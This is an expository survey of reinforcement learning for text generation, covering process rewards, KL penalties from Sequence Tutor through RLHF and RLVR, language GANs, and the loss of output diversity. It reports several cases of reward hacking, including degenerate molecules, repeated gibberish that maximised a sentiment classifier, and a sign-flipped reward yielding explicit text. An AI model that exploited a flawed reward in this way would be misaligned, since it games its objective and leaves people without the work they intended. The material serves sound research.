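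DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step, while developing R1 and gave three reasons for leaving them out of the final training. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels are too expensive at scale. The policy also learns to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining that model takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished answers, and its reasons leave open whether accurate scores for each step would help in training.

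Work from 2025 suggests that process rewards can help train a policy. *Stop Summation*, by Cheng and colleagues, attributes much of the exploitation to summing the step rewards. In their experiments, training on the sum collapsed almost at once. They then valued a solution by the lowest reward among its remaining steps, which padding with easy steps cannot raise. A policy trained this way matched one trained on checked answers in about 30% of the training steps. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, by Cui and colleagues, addresses the cost of labels by learning token-level rewards from final answers alone and updating them as the policy changes. With these rewards added, RLOO reached the same training reward in 40% of the training steps it needed without them.

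On-policy distillation also gives a reward for every token, though the teacher's guidance becomes less useful as the student's answer gets longer. BLEU increments came from the same score as the final reward, so they could reduce noise but added no new information. A teacher or a good process reward model, by contrast, adds information that the final score does not contain. This can speed up learning, but for the same reason, errors in that information can make the policy worse.

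Reward shaping in its original form was not carried over to RLHF or RLVR, because a reward model trained on complete answers is unreliable on half an answer, and a program that checks the final number gives every unfinished solution a zero. With such a checker, every increment before the last would be zero, leaving the single final reward that shaping was meant to replace. The broader idea of rewarding intermediate progress is better described as rediscovered, since process reward models grew out of work on mathematical reasoning and use human or learned judgements of each step. Wu and colleagues' finding that intermediate rewards make almost no difference was sound for increments of BLEU in single sentences, but it did not hold for long chains of reasoning with a separate source of feedback on each step.

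## Keeping a trained model close to its starting point

If a policy is rewarded for winning a negotiation, whether or not it uses English, its score can rise while its text becomes less and less like human language. Researchers call this language drift. To prevent it, some early groups working on text generation continued maximum likelihood training alongside reinforcement learning. Others penalised the policy for moving away from the model it started as, and that penalty became a standard part of RLHF.

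### Negotiating agents

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide five to seven books, hats and balls through written conversation. Each agent had private values for the items and earned the total value of those it received, up to 10 points, or nothing if the two failed to agree. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people, trained a network to imitate them, and then trained it further with REINFORCE by having it negotiate with a copy of itself.

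When both copies learned, their messages diverged from human language. The reward depended only on the final division of the items, so any code the two copies shared would have worked as well as English. Lewis and colleagues therefore trained only one copy and kept the other fixed, so that the learner always exchanged messages with a model trained on human dialogues. They also made one maximum likelihood update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

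These measures limited the drift but did not stop it. The policy's perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, although Lewis and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect different bargaining choices instead of worse language. The gains from training against a fixed partner also did not carry over to people. The policy beat that partner by 7.1 points to 4.2, but against people it averaged 4.3, less than the 4.7 of the model that only imitated, mainly because fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal (67.3%, compared with 76.5%). Agents trained for reward tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked on the imitation model but made people walk away.

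### Mixing in the supervised objective

Google's translation team had combined the two kinds of training in 2016, within a single objective:

$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{O}_{\text{ML}} + \mathcal{O}_{\text{RL}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.017$$

Here $\mathcal{O}_{\text{ML}}$ is the log-probability of the human translations and $\mathcal{O}_{\text{RL}}$ is the expected reward. Google said it mixed the two to stabilise training. Paulus and colleagues cite this mixture and used a similar one for summaries, weighting the reinforcement learning loss by 0.9984 and the maximum likelihood loss by 0.0016. They included the likelihood term for a different purpose, expecting it to make the summaries more natural because a language model captures how readable a text is.

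A term with a tiny weight can still have a large influence, because influence also depends on the updates the term produces. The likelihood term always pushes towards the human text, while the reward term multiplies its update by the difference between two scores, which is often small and changes sign from one sample to the next. In Paulus and colleagues' experiment, the mixture restored the readability lost by training on reward alone. On their second dataset, of New York Times articles, ROUGE-1 was only slightly lower with the mixture (47.03) than without it (47.22).

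Mixing requires human-written outputs for the task, which may not exist. It also acts only on human text, keeping that text probable without directly penalising strange outputs from the policy. In Huszár's terms, it controls the divergence averaged over real text, but drift appears in the divergence averaged over the model's own output.

### Sequence Tutor

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) penalised that second kind of divergence in *Sequence Tutor*. They objected that methods such as MIXER use maximum likelihood only to give reinforcement learning a good start, and then let reinforcement learning overwrite what the model has learned. This is harmful when the reward is incomplete. Their own rewards were rules from a melody textbook and formulas for judging molecules, and they did not expect either to capture everything that mattered.

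The method comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues a reward while staying close to a given policy. Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and trained a second copy to maximise

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Multiplying by $c$ gives the RLHF objective, with $c$ in the place of $\beta$. Written out token by token, the policy receives

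$$\frac{r_t}{c} + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The middle term favours tokens to which the original network assigns high probability. The last term favours spreading probability over several tokens. Without the last term, the best policy would always choose the same token in a given situation.

For the music experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs. It repeated notes too often and its tunes wandered. They then trained it further to follow rules such as staying in key, resolving large leaps in pitch and repeating short motifs. They compared three learning algorithms that all estimate the future reward of each possible next note. The first includes only the middle term above, while Ψ-learning and G-learning use the full objective. G-learning also multiplies its estimates by the original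 network's probabilities whenever it picks a note.

| | Original network | Middle term only | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetitions | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes belonging to a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |

A fourth network trained on the rules alone. By the end, the original network gave the fourth network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026. Random choice among the 38 possible actions would score the same, so the fourth network had lost nearly everything it had learned from real songs. The other three stayed closer to the original throughout 3 million training steps. G-learning stayed closest, but it put more than a quarter of its notes outside the key, which the original almost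 never did, so a small average distance from the starting model does not guarantee that training preserves a particular good behavior.

In 192 comparisons, listeners preferred the melodies of all three constrained networks to the original network's, and liked G-learning's least of the three. The listening test did not include the network trained on the rules alone, so it does not show whether training without the constraint would have produced worse melodies.

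In the second experiment, the network wrote molecules as strings of characters, and the reward favoured valid, drug-like molecules that are easy to make. The share of valid strings rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, and the molecules became easier to synthesise, but an overall measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. During development, the model had exploited the reward by writing the single letter "N" or long chains of carbon atoms, so Jaques and colleagues added deductions to prevent this. The final model still tended to produce simple molecules with a lot of carbon. The penalty for departing from the original network did little to prevent this because carbon was already very likely under that network.

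### Chatbots with and without the penalty

Two years later, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on chatbots with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. The rewards were based on signs of enjoyment in recorded conversations, such as positive sentiment, long replies and the number of times a user typed "ha", with an added reward for asking questions. The chatbots trained on 14,232 recorded exchanges and could not try out new replies during training. An algorithm that never tests its replies tends to overestimate the value of unfamiliar ones, so the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model had a second purpose, which was to keep the chatbots among replies for which they had evidence.

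Without the penalty, a chatbot learned to ask a question every turn and to use the maximum of 30 tokens per sentence, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" People who talked to the chatbots rated this one 2.36 out of 7 for fluency and 1.87 for quality, compared with 3.24 and 2.38 for the same algorithm with the penalty. The penalised chatbots' total ratings were higher by a statistically significant margin.

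The penalty had kept reinforcement learning from ruining the model, but the rewards had not improved its conversation. According to a footnote, users reacted more positively to the penalised chatbots than to the pretrained model but rated their quality no higher. A follow-up by a related team, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), kept the penalty and reported improvements over other methods of learning from recorded data, with ratings from 80 users.

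### The best policy under a KL penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy, and define a new distribution by multiplying each output's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the total is one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward cancels $\pi_0$ from the objective:

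$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. A KL penalty is meant to change the best policy, unlike potential-based reward shaping, which leaves it unchanged.

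The three translations from the first worked example have starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. At $\beta = 1$, the multiplied values are 0.895, 0.495 and 0.246. Dividing each by their sum, 1.636, gives the second row of the table.

| Best policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0 |
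| $\beta = 1$ | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.83 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.30 |

A difference in reward changes the odds more when the weight $\beta$ is smaller. C's reward is 0.5 higher than A's, which multiplies the odds of C against A by $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ at $\beta = 1$ and by $e^{5} = 148$ at $\beta = 0.1$.

Now suppose that C's reward is wrong, and that a reader would give C a score of 0. By that reader's scores, average quality falls from 0.39 under the starting policy to 0.37 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.04 at $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty does not depend on which rewards are wrong, so it limits the damage from a flawed reward only by limiting the effect of all rewards.

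The KL penalty works much better against outputs that the starting model would almost never write. If C had begun with a probability of one in a million, and A and B had shared the rest in the same ratio as before, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would still choose C only about once in 10,000 times. Gibberish starts out that rare under a good language model, but long carbon chains, padded answers and copied sentences are more common, which helps to explain why these faults survive the penalty.

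### The penalty in RLHF

RLHF's KL constraint can be traced back to the work on melodies. Ziegler and colleagues write that they follow both papers by Jaques's teams in using one. They use it to keep the outputs varied, to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and to define part of the task. In their experiments on continuing a story in a given style, raters judged only the style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. In some runs they also adjusted $\beta$ automatically, raising it when the policy had moved further than a chosen distance from its starting point and lowering it when the policy was too close.

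Ziegler and colleagues tested a policy without the penalty, using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to reward positive sentiment. The policy continued every story with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text a score of about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of positive sentiment. They then tried a bonus for entropy alone, which corresponds to keeping the last term of Sequence Tutor's objective and dropping the middle one. The output was more varied and scored as highly, but it was still gibberish because the bonus rewarded variety without favoring English text.

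A programming error produced the opposite combination, a model that wrote fluently but was trained toward the lowest ratings. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, but it affected the penalty too, so the model still stayed close to natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and by morning the model was writing such text however innocent the opening.

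OpenAI kept the penalty in its later systems, including InstructGPT, but found that it did not protect abilities outside the training task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The remedy was to add the log-probability of ordinary pretraining text to the objective:

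$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Adding the pretraining term with a suitable $\gamma$ reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, the two reading comprehension tests that OpenAI used to tune $\gamma$, and reduced the reward only slightly. When OpenAI raised $\beta$ instead, the reward fell considerably and the scores never fully recovered. This is probably because the KL penalty measures change only in answers to the training prompts, while the pretraining term acts on a much wider range of text. Even with the mixture, InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 on some tests, and raters' preferences changed little.

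This objective has the same form as the ones used by Google and by Paulus and colleagues, but with general text instead of reference translations or summaries. The passage that introduces it cites neither paper. OpenAI's researchers probably knew of the precedent, since Ziegler and colleagues cite both papers for their rewards, but nothing in the published account shows that the idea came from them.

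### A Bayesian reading

Ziegler and colleagues stated the formula for the best policy without deriving it. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gave a short proof along the lines above. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interpreted the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. Training approximates the posterior by reducing the policy's divergence from it, which statisticians call variational inference.

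This interpretation separates the choice of a target distribution from the choice of how to obtain it. If a chatbot must never swear, the target can give zero probability to every answer with a swear word and keep the others in their original proportions. One can then train a model towards that distribution, or draw answers from the original model and discard those with swear words. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which simulates reinforcement learning for black-box agents, repeats the proof and credits it to this work.

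Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for language models. Maximising reward alone puts all probability on the best-scoring output, even when the reward is perfect. They attribute RLHF's success to the divergence term, because methods that match a target distribution without maximising reward also work well. Their argument is strongest for open-ended writing. They acknowledge that a user may want only the best output for translation or summarisation, although they see advantages in keeping the whole distribution for those tasks too.

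They also concede that their account does not yet explain why reward in RLHF grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. The formula does produce this pattern for small changes. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward under the starting model, the best policy gains about $\sigma^2/\beta$ in reward at a divergence of about $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, so the gain is $\sigma$ times the square root of twice the divergence. This approximation does not explain why the pattern continues over long training runs.

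Training may not reach the optimum that the formula describes. Where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best possible reward at a given divergence, their policies fell well short of it after 2 million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. An explicit penalty may also have little benefit over stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which the penalty increased the imperfect reward model's score at a given divergence, but not the true reward.

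### Reasoning models without the penalty

Most of the reasons for the penalty are weaker in RLVR. A program that compares a final number with the right answer does not become less accurate when the policy writes in an unfamiliar style. The policy also has to change a great deal, from writing short answers to writing thousands of tokens of reasoning, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop the penalty in *DAPO* for this reason. Dropping it also saves the memory and computation that the frozen copy requires.

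With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula shows what the penalty would do. If the starting model solves a problem with probability $p$, the best policy solves it with probability

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

For a problem that the starting model solves once in 1,000 attempts, this is 0.3% at $\beta = 1$ and 96% at $\beta = 0.1$. A strong penalty therefore limits accuracy mainly on hard problems. A weak penalty hardly limits accuracy but still affects which correct answers the policy gives, because all correct answers keep their original odds relative to each other.

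*DAPO* does not measure the effect of dropping the penalty separately from its other changes. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, compared PPO training of a base model with the penalty in the reward, with the penalty in the loss, and with no penalty. Training without the penalty was stable and gave the best results. DeepSeek reported in 2025, in its paper on V3.2, that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics, while other subjects benefit from different strengths.

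In *ProRL*, however, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) kept the penalty for a long run of more than 2,000 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, because it made training more stable and slowed the loss of entropy. They periodically replaced the frozen copy with a recent version of the policy so that the policy could keep improving. They suggest that the results against the penalty came mostly from base models, whereas their model could already write coherent reasoning, so drifting from its starting point could do more harm.

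Removing the penalty also does less damage than the early experiments suggest. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty forgot less of their earlier abilities than models that reached the same performance on a new task through supervised training. How much a model forgot depended closely on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. A policy gradient reinforces only what the policy already writes, so it tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

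Language drift still occurs, however. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, with a $\beta$ of only 0.001 and a frozen copy that it replaced every 400 steps. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance. As in the 2017 negotiations, the main reward did not depend on the language of the intermediate text.

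Ziegler and colleagues carried the KL penalty over into RLHF and cited the earlier work when they adopted it. The mixed objective looks more like a rediscovery, although it could plausibly have come from the earlier papers. The warning that a policy degenerates without a constraint no longer held for RLVR on mathematics, where the reward is hard to exploit and the starting model is strong. It still holds for learned rewards, and a policy can degenerate in a milder way when the checker doesn't assess how the reasoning is written.

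## Language GANs and the loss of variety

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a fixed reward. Another option is to retrain the reward as the policy changes, so that an exploit stops working once the policy overuses it. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, work this way. They soon produced realistic images, and from 2016 researchers tried to repeat that success with text. The early results looked better than they were because most papers measured the quality of the text but not its variety.

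### A generator and a discriminator

A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability $D(y)$ that a sample $y$ is real. If $P$ is the distribution of real text and $Q$ the generator's, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_{Q}\, \max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[\log(1 - D(y))]$$

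The discriminator raises it by telling real samples from generated ones, and the generator lowers it by producing samples that pass for real. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(y) = \frac{P(y)}{P(y) + Q(y)}$$

A text scores above one half if it is more common in real data than in the generator's output. If the two distributions are equal, every text scores one half and the generator has nothing left to learn.

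In an image GAN, the generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would alter the score. A word can't be changed slightly in the same way, because the vocabulary rarely contains a word that differs slightly from "plan" in the direction the gradient indicates. Policy gradient avoids this problem, as it did with BLEU, because it needs only the score of a finished text.

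Suppose sentences A, B and C are equally common in real text, and the generator writes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The best discriminator gives them scores of 0.36, 0.53 and 0.77, so policy gradient correctly moves probability towards C. But if the discriminator then stays fixed, a generator that writes only C gets the highest expected reward. A retrained discriminator would lower C's score to 0.25 and raise the other two almost to 1, and the generator might switch to one of those instead. GAN researchers use the term "mode collapse" for a generator producing only a few of the kinds of sample found in the data.

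### SeqGAN

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) wrote in *SeqGAN* that they were the first to extend GANs to sequences of discrete tokens. They wanted to remove exposure bias, and accepted Huszár's proof that scheduled sampling does not remove it. They also wanted a reward for tasks such as writing poems, where there may be no metric like BLEU.

The generator, a small recurrent network, first learns to imitate human text by maximum likelihood, and the discriminator learns to tell the generator's samples from that text. The two then take turns. The generator writes a sentence, receives a reward for each token, and makes a policy gradient update. After a set number of these updates, the discriminator trains on fresh samples mixed with an equal number of human-written ones.

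The discriminator can judge only complete sentences, so the algorithm estimates the value of each token by rollouts. It keeps the text up to and including that token, has the generator complete it $N$ times by random sampling, and averages the scores:

$$\hat Q(y_t;\, y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(y^{(n)}\big)$$

If three completions of "the committee approved the plan" score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the word "plan" receives their average, 0.7. This method needs no critic, but it takes a lot of computation. At 16 completions per position, a 20-token sentence requires 304 completions, since the last token needs none.

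Yu and colleagues tested the method with a recurrent network with random weights, called the oracle, which stood in for the source of real text and let them compute the true probability of any sequence. The oracle generated 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens. Each trained generator then wrote 100,000 sequences, and its score was their average negative log-probability under the oracle (lower is better). Maximum likelihood training scored 9.038, scheduled sampling 8.985, policy gradient with a BLEU reward 8.946, and SeqGAN 8.736.

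SeqGAN also did well on real text. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged whether a person or a machine wrote each of 60 short poems. They attributed 60% of the real poems to people, 54% of SeqGAN's, and 42% of those from the model trained by maximum likelihood. With only 20 poems of each kind, the choice of poems could have affected the result.

Training was unstable when the generator made many updates between discriminator updates. The generator improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Updating the discriminator more often, on more of the generator's samples, made training more stable.

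### A score that ignored variety

Yu and colleagues justified their synthetic test with Huszár's argument that a model should be judged by its own output. But they used only part of his objective. The reverse KL divergence splits into two terms:

$$\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[\log P(y)]}_{\text{the oracle test}} \;-\; \underbrace{H(Q)}_{\text{entropy of } Q}$$

The test measures the first term but not the second, which rewards variety. A generator that always writes the oracle's most likely sequence therefore gets the best possible score.

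Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, point out this flaw and a similar one in the test on real text. That test used a form of BLEU that counts how many of a sample's word sequences occur anywhere in a reference corpus, so a model that only repeated one good sentence would score perfectly. The papers on SeqGAN's successors, including RankGAN, MaliGAN, TextGAN and LeakGAN, used the same evaluation, and nearly all of them measured only quality.

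In 2018 other researchers introduced Self-BLEU, which compares each generated sentence with the model's other sentences. A high value means the sentences resemble one another. The table shows BLEU and Self-BLEU for sequences of up to five words on a set of news sentences. Caccia and colleagues took most of their GAN scores from the survey *Neural Text Generation* (2018), which shares some authors with SeqGAN.

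| | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Real news sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

TextGAN beats SeqGAN on BLEU even though it writes almost the same sentence every time. The maximum likelihood model beats LeakGAN on both quality and variety. SeqGAN's output is more varied than the maximum likelihood model's but much lower in quality, so this table alone doesn't show which of those two models is better.

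### The temperature sweep

Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choices more or less predictable without retraining it. At temperature $\tau$, the system divides the logits by $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities, which is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling:

$$p_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

If a model gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. In Caccia and colleagues' examples from a news model, the grammar broke down at temperature 2. At 1 the sentences were grammatical but often incoherent, and at 0.7 they were good and still varied. At 0 the model wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

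A GAN might score higher on quality only because training has made its choices more predictable, which anyone could achieve with an ordinary model by lowering the temperature. On the oracle test, that was enough to beat every GAN:

| Model | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL-GAN | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
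| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At the temperature in the last row, the model repeats a single sequence, so that result is not an achievement. Caccia and colleagues therefore proposed a temperature sweep, in which they sample from each model at many temperatures and plot quality against variety. This gives a curve for each model instead of a point. If one model's curve is better everywhere, that model gives higher quality at any level of variety.

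On the synthetic data, they measured variety by the probability each generator gave to held-out sequences. On news, they used BLEU with Self-BLEU, plus a pair of scores meant to capture more than short word sequences. The quality score comes from a language model trained on real text and tested on the generated text. The variety score comes from a language model trained on the generated text and tested on real text, where it does badly if the generated text covers only a small part of what people write.

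Most of the official GAN code the researchers tried produced models that collapsed badly. To test a stronger GAN, they wrote their own version of SeqGAN with improvements from later papers and tried 300 configurations. They tried a sixth as many for the maximum likelihood model, which still beat all the GANs trained with policy gradient at every level of variety, on both synthetic data and news. Cooperative training, a method outside that group, matched the maximum likelihood model on synthetic data but did worse on news.

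The best GAN configurations used the smallest learning rates and a lot of maximum likelihood pretraining, so they changed the pretrained model as little as possible. Once adversarial training began, the generator's entropy dropped sharply. Raising the temperature during training did not help, because the generator adapted by becoming more predictable at the normal temperature.

All of these measures are automatic, and BLEU was a poor measure of quality. The maximum likelihood model's sentences were often incoherent at the temperature where its BLEU equalled that of real news. They were consistently good only when BLEU was about twice as high. Changing the temperature word by word is also a crude way to trade variety for quality. Beam search with random sampling gave a slightly better trade-off, but it could only be adjusted in large steps. Neither weakness obviously favours maximum likelihood.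 Two other groups reached the same result with their own sweeps in 2019.

### ScratchGAN

One of those groups, at DeepMind, also gave the strongest reply. If the best GANs barely moved from their starting point, the initial maximum likelihood training may have been holding them back. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) therefore skipped that step and trained a generator, ScratchGAN, from random weights using only a discriminator's scores.

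When a language GAN is trained from scratch, its early sentences are all obviously fake, so a single score at the end of each gives the generator nothing to learn from. ScratchGAN's discriminator scores every prefix and gives each token a reward of $2D - 1$, where $D$ is the discriminator's output. These rewards also replace SeqGAN's computationally intensive rollouts. Very large batches made the updates less noisy and brought the biggest improvement. Standard techniques to stop the discriminator from memorising its training data also helped a lot. In 50 runs with different random seeds, training never diverged or collapsed.

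ScratchGAN came close to maximum likelihood training overall and did slightly better on Fréchet embedding distance. This is the distance between two normal distributions, one fitted to vectors representing real sentences and the other to vectors representing generated ones. It is sensitive to both quality and variety, but less so to word order. ScratchGAN did worse on other measures. Its perplexity on real news sentences was 154, compared with 42 for maximum likelihood, and its samples were less varied according to the language model scores. Perplexity favours a model trained to minimise it, as de Masson d'Autume and colleagues note, but a high value also means that the model gives too little probability to many real sentences. They also found that a simple model of five-word sequences scored 20.67 on BLEU, against 20.73 for real text, although its sentences were very poor.

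An identity that they repeat from the MaliGAN paper helps to explain why variety is hard to keep. Maximum likelihood training is equivalent to REINFORCE with the reward $P(y)/Q(y)$, which grows without limit as a real text becomes rarer in the model's output. Using the softmax derivative from the first worked example, the gradient on the logit of text $j$ is

$$Q_j\left(\frac{P_j}{Q_j} - 1\right) = P_j - Q_j \quad \text{(maximum likelihood)}, \qquad Q_j\,\big(D_j - \bar D\big) \quad \text{(discriminator)}$$

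where $\bar D$ is the generator's average score. Suppose a sentence makes up a third of real text but the generator now writes it once in a million times. Maximum likelihood pushes its logit up with a gradient of about 0.33. The discriminator's score cannot exceed 1, so the gradient in a GAN is at most one millionth. A GAN can therefore hardly recover a kind of text that it has stopped writing.

### Variety after RLHF

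A reward model in RLHF does much the same job as a discriminator, but it usually stays fixed while the policy trains. The forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) applied the GAN researchers' term to GPT models that kept giving the same few answers. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low entropy as a characteristic of models trained with RLHF.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after RLHF, drawing 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, though they contradicted one another about as often as before. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. This did not happen when the reward model was used only to pick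 the best of 16 supervised outputs, so the reward model alone was not the cause.

A stronger KL penalty lowered both quality and variety, although it should have kept the policy closer to the more varied supervised model. Kirk and colleagues also tried to measure variety in answers to general instructions but found no meaningful difference, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

Kirk and colleagues sampled both the RLHF model and the supervised model at temperature 1 for their main comparison. This is fair in one sense, but it doesn't show how each model's quality and variety change with temperature, as a sweep would. Suppose RLHF only changed probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The new model would look less varied at the same temperature, but sampling it at temperature 2 would restore the original probabilities. Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred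 the RLHF model's summaries, while the supervised model's were more varied. As with the comparison between SeqGAN and the maximum likelihood model, results at one temperature don't show whether one model is better at every level of variety.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of variety through each stage of training. It uses the 7-billion-parameter models of Olmo 3, whose developers release the training data and intermediate versions. The Think models learn to reason before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO, a direct alignment algorithm) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Other versions go straight from the pretrained model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how the average distance in meaning between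 16 answers to the same prompt changed over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the pretrained model's value.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep first drop in the Think models to the supervised data, which came from only two teacher models. The Instruct models started from the supervised Think model but were trained on data from more sources, and they regained part of the lost variety. The number of sources may also explain why Kirk and colleagues found the loss at a different stage, since their supervised model had learned from summaries by many Reddit users.

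The 93% in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because training that changes quality very little is also less likely to reduce variety. On school mathematics problems, the models trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 50% to 61%, close to the pretrained model's 56%, while the final Think model solved 93%.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions and 57% to 64% remained on mathematics, but less than a tenth remained on one of the coding tests. On creative writing, where answers aren't simply right or wrong, variety fell by 63%, while the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the trained models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

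Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that the loss of variety lies in the model's weights, because making the Think models answer without reasoning did not restore it. Their own figures include an exception for summaries of Reddit posts, where the distance between answers rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the pretrained model's 0.35. But leaving out the reasoning also made the summaries much worse, so the added variety may have been mostly errors.

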